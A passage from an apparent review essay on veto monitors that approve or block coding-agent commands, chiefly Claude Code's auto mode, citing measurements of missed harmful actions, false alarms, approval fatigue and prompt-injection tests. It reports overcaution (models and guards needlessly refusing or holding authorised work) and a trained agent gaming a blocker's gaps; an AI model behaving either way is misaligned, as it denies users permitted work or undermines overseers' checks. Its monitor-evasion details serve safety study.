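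The designers of these systems also knew the right response in advance. Pulling up avoids the ground, and braking usually avoids the car in front. A coding agent has no single response that is safe in every task. Blocking a command often comes close, but partway through a task it may be better to finish the step, undo it or ask the user, and choosing among these takes much the same knowledge as doing the task.

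Finally, the system under control doesn't learn from the override. An F-16 doesn't get better at evading Auto GCAS, and the imitation-trained policy that Jäger and colleagues protected was not rewarded for getting past the switch. Pilots and drivers do learn, and some may pay less attention because they expect the override to save them, but they don't want to crash. The *Road Runner* agent earned points for deaths that its Blocker missed, and it learned to repeat them. The good record of emergency braking therefore applies most directly to policies that developers have stopped training. If training continues, the record of past interventions may no longer apply to the current policy.

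## Monitors over language-model agents: benchmark tests and use

No instrument can measure how close a coding agent is to a harmful deletion, so developers use language models to judge it. The best-documented example is auto mode, the veto module that Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026. Until then, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command, and users who tired of the prompts could turn them all off. In auto mode, a second model, the *classifier*, approves commands in the user's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

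### How auto mode judges an action

In auto mode, fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and block whatever the user has forbidden outright. Riskier actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. Its instructions list what to block, such as mass deletions, and require it to judge an action by its effects, however the command is worded. Anything the agent decided to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it.

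Anthropic's classifier first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so few need the slower one.

In the mouse midbrain, a noise filter comes before the easily triggered stage, whereas auto mode puts its sensitive stage first and uses a more careful stage to correct it. Auto mode can use this order because the command doesn't run until the check is finished. But both stages receive the same input, so the second can correct a hasty classification by the first but can't supply information missing from that input.

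### What the classifier sees

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. The monitor therefore receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real cases when given everything, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it. With only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

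Withholding the results leaves gaps in the classifier's information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that don't come from the agent, the software equivalent of giving an override its own sensors. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

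### What follows a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore usually continue the task with one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. In March, auto mode ended unattended runs at this point because there was nobody to ask. Under the current rules, an unattended run continues, but the blocked action still doesn't happen. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

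The user can override many blocks, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. Each approval normally covers one action. A few prohibitions cannot be overridden this way, including the one on sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To take a prohibited action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### The first measurements

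In March 2026, Anthropic measured both kinds of error after each stage. An action is "overeager" when an agent, while trying to help, goes further than its user allowed.

| Test set | Error measured | After the quick check | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

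The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged. It can reduce false alarms by releasing harmless actions, but it can also release harmful ones, and it can't catch any that the first stage missed. Here it cut false alarms from 850 to 40. Because harmful actions are rare, that greatly raises the share of blocks that are correct. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one block in ninety would be correct after the first stage alone, compared with one in six after both.

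The rise in misses is less certain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the full system missed about nine. The true rate could be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same actions, so its 6.6% may be too favourable. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Changes to its instructions did more harm than good.

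### How well people review commands

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Many users stop reading approval prompts after seeing enough of them, which is called *approval fatigue*. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users do push back on some things, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

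In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not really have run. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same ones (89%). Anthropic reported enough figures to calculate how their blocks overlapped.

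| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so an inattentive person adds very little to a working classifier. The testers also became less attentive during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

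The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database was at stake. The account of the study also gives no false alarm rate for either side, which matters because a module that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven, so the model's correct referrals did not stop them. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, though, since one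 of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked even less. They could tell the assistant to always or never take a certain kind of action, such as spending money, but they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about actions outside the task, they approved two-thirds of them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource, so a guard that prompts them too often can produce worse oversight than one that rarely does. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports this. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts were no stricter than people who saw 18. Both sessions may have been too short for fatigue to matter, but the result suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough if people don't know what to refuse.

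Poor review also contributes to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that poor user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns developers not to treat repeated approval as trust, because it can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A module that learned its threshold from such approvals would be learning from users who had stopped checking the agent's actions.

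### What a company can show about its own product

In May and June 2026, Anthropic used records that outsiders can't easily get to compare real agent sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. A language model graded the harm, and its errors may also have affected the comparison.

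A company also decides what to test, and it can improve its product on the same cases it later reports. Outside testers can guard against this by keeping some cases secret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful artificial attacks and kept another secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, and it caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed. This is good evidence that the classifier improved in general, but it isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

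Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with planted malicious instructions ten times on each model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the check switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the check, this test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. The effect of a check is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded when it ran unguarded, compared with 42 when it ran under OpenAI's own reviewer.

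Anthropic commissioned both evaluations. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Independent tests of both errors

In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks whose instructions were deliberately unclear about the permitted scope or risk. The system missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the harmless ones. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer unclear instructions. They show that a veto module's error rates depend on the mix of tasks, so rates measured on one mix can't be applied to another.

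When the evidence is complete, models instead err towards holding actions they should allow. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) presented language models with 106 workplace decisions, each with the relevant records, and asked whether an agent should proceed or wait for a person. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

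Many of the needless holds involved a danger that somebody had already dealt with. Serdar and Mertayak based some cases on well-known scandals, such as an automated system that sent out unlawful debt notices, and then wrote versions in which signed records showed everything was in order. The models were right in 98.5% of the original cases but only 63.8% of the reversed ones. In one reversed case, all 30 combinations held a credit limit increase even though the fairness checks had been completed. The models seem to have reacted to the resemblance to the original cases, much as a person with a phobia can still fear a spider they know is harmless.

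The size of the gap depends on who decides the right answers. When the majority view of three independent raters decided them, the difference between original and reversed cases shrank to about four points, although needless holds overall rose to 41.1%. The authorised cases may also have been harder than the unsafe ones, which the researchers could not check. The models only read descriptions. The models tested were available by early June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

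Giving the monitor better evidence can reduce both errors. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a veto module that runs each command in an isolated environment, shows a language model what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. The paper compares Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks in which a coding agent could cause harm. It also uses 102 tasks in which a command destroyed a file the user needed, each with a "safe twin" in which the same command did no damage.

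| System | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto module | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, another guard model | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode in this comparison used an OpenAI model as its classifier and supervised a Chinese agent, so the figures don't describe Claude Code as Anthropic supplies it. Wu and colleagues also designed Caper and built the set of twins. Their most useful comparison varies only the information given to the approving model. Without a report of the effects, the model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it had to predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it was given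 the actual effects, it let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins.

A stricter model could prevent the harm, but it needed observation to tell the dangerous command from its harmless counterpart. The method adds about half a second to each allowed command, on top of a typical three seconds for the judgement. It suits actions that software can undo, such as file changes, but not sending an email.

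Models built to guard agents don't always do better than general ones. *OSGuard* (2026) tests monitors on the actions of agents that operate a computer. The dedicated guard DeAction correctly judged 35.2% of the explicitly unsafe actions, while a general Claude model with suitable instructions correctly judged 57.1%, so neither would be enough alone.

### Blocking and refusing harmless work

Guard models often react to the kind of tool an agent uses rather than to what the agent does with it. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms from its own guard by hand and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7%, the agent had safely handled something suspicious.

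A monitor's position also affects how often it raises false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in a physical or simulated space, tested Meta's Llama Guard at two points. It raised false alarms on 18.39% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plan, but on only 2.68% when it checked the agent's input at the earlier perception stage. With the guard at the perception stage, the agent completed almost as many safe tasks as it did without a guard (59.2% compared with 61.9%). *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 47.2% of harmless requests from AgentHarm, a set of tasks for testing agents.

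Adding safeguards makes this worse because each one brings its own false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts. An unprotected chat model refused 8% of them. With a guard model in front of it, 26% went unanswered, and with a stack of six other safeguards, 56% did. One of those six, an instruction that primed the model to refuse, left 39% unanswered by itself. A developer who adds a layer therefore has to measure the false alarms of the whole stack.

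A task may be lost because the policy itself refuses it, rather than because the veto module blocks it. The refusal rate depends heavily on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three models with public weights refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 ordinary chat prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. These models refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore now weak evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests.

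Models that refuse more often aren't reliably safer. In an audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found needless refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between this rate and how often a model complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Some models are evidently better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Because this is a comparison across models, making any one model less cautious may still lead it to comply with more harmful requests.

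Refusals can also lead to more refusals, a kind of feedback Nesse described in panic attacks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals in agents' histories and then gave the agents ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, refused none of these tasks at first but 14.8% after 20 examples. Some other models hardly changed. Auto mode notifies the agent when it blocks an action, so its developers would need to check whether a run of false alarms makes the agent give up on permitted work.

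### Monitors in daily use

OpenAI has a comparable reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. These figures measure convenience, not the reviewer's accuracy, since either a good reviewer of mostly harmless requests or a lax reviewer could approve 99% of them. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the reviewer can make mistakes and should complement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it.

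Use over long periods also exposes problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during internal use in ways earlier evaluations hadn't covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

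Some of Anthropic's customers use auto mode for routine work and leave other decisions to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto from mid-May 2026 onwards included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when a session touches the company's live systems and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set it not to approve messages to other people. Both engineers review only a small number of decisions themselves, which makes approval fatigue less likely.
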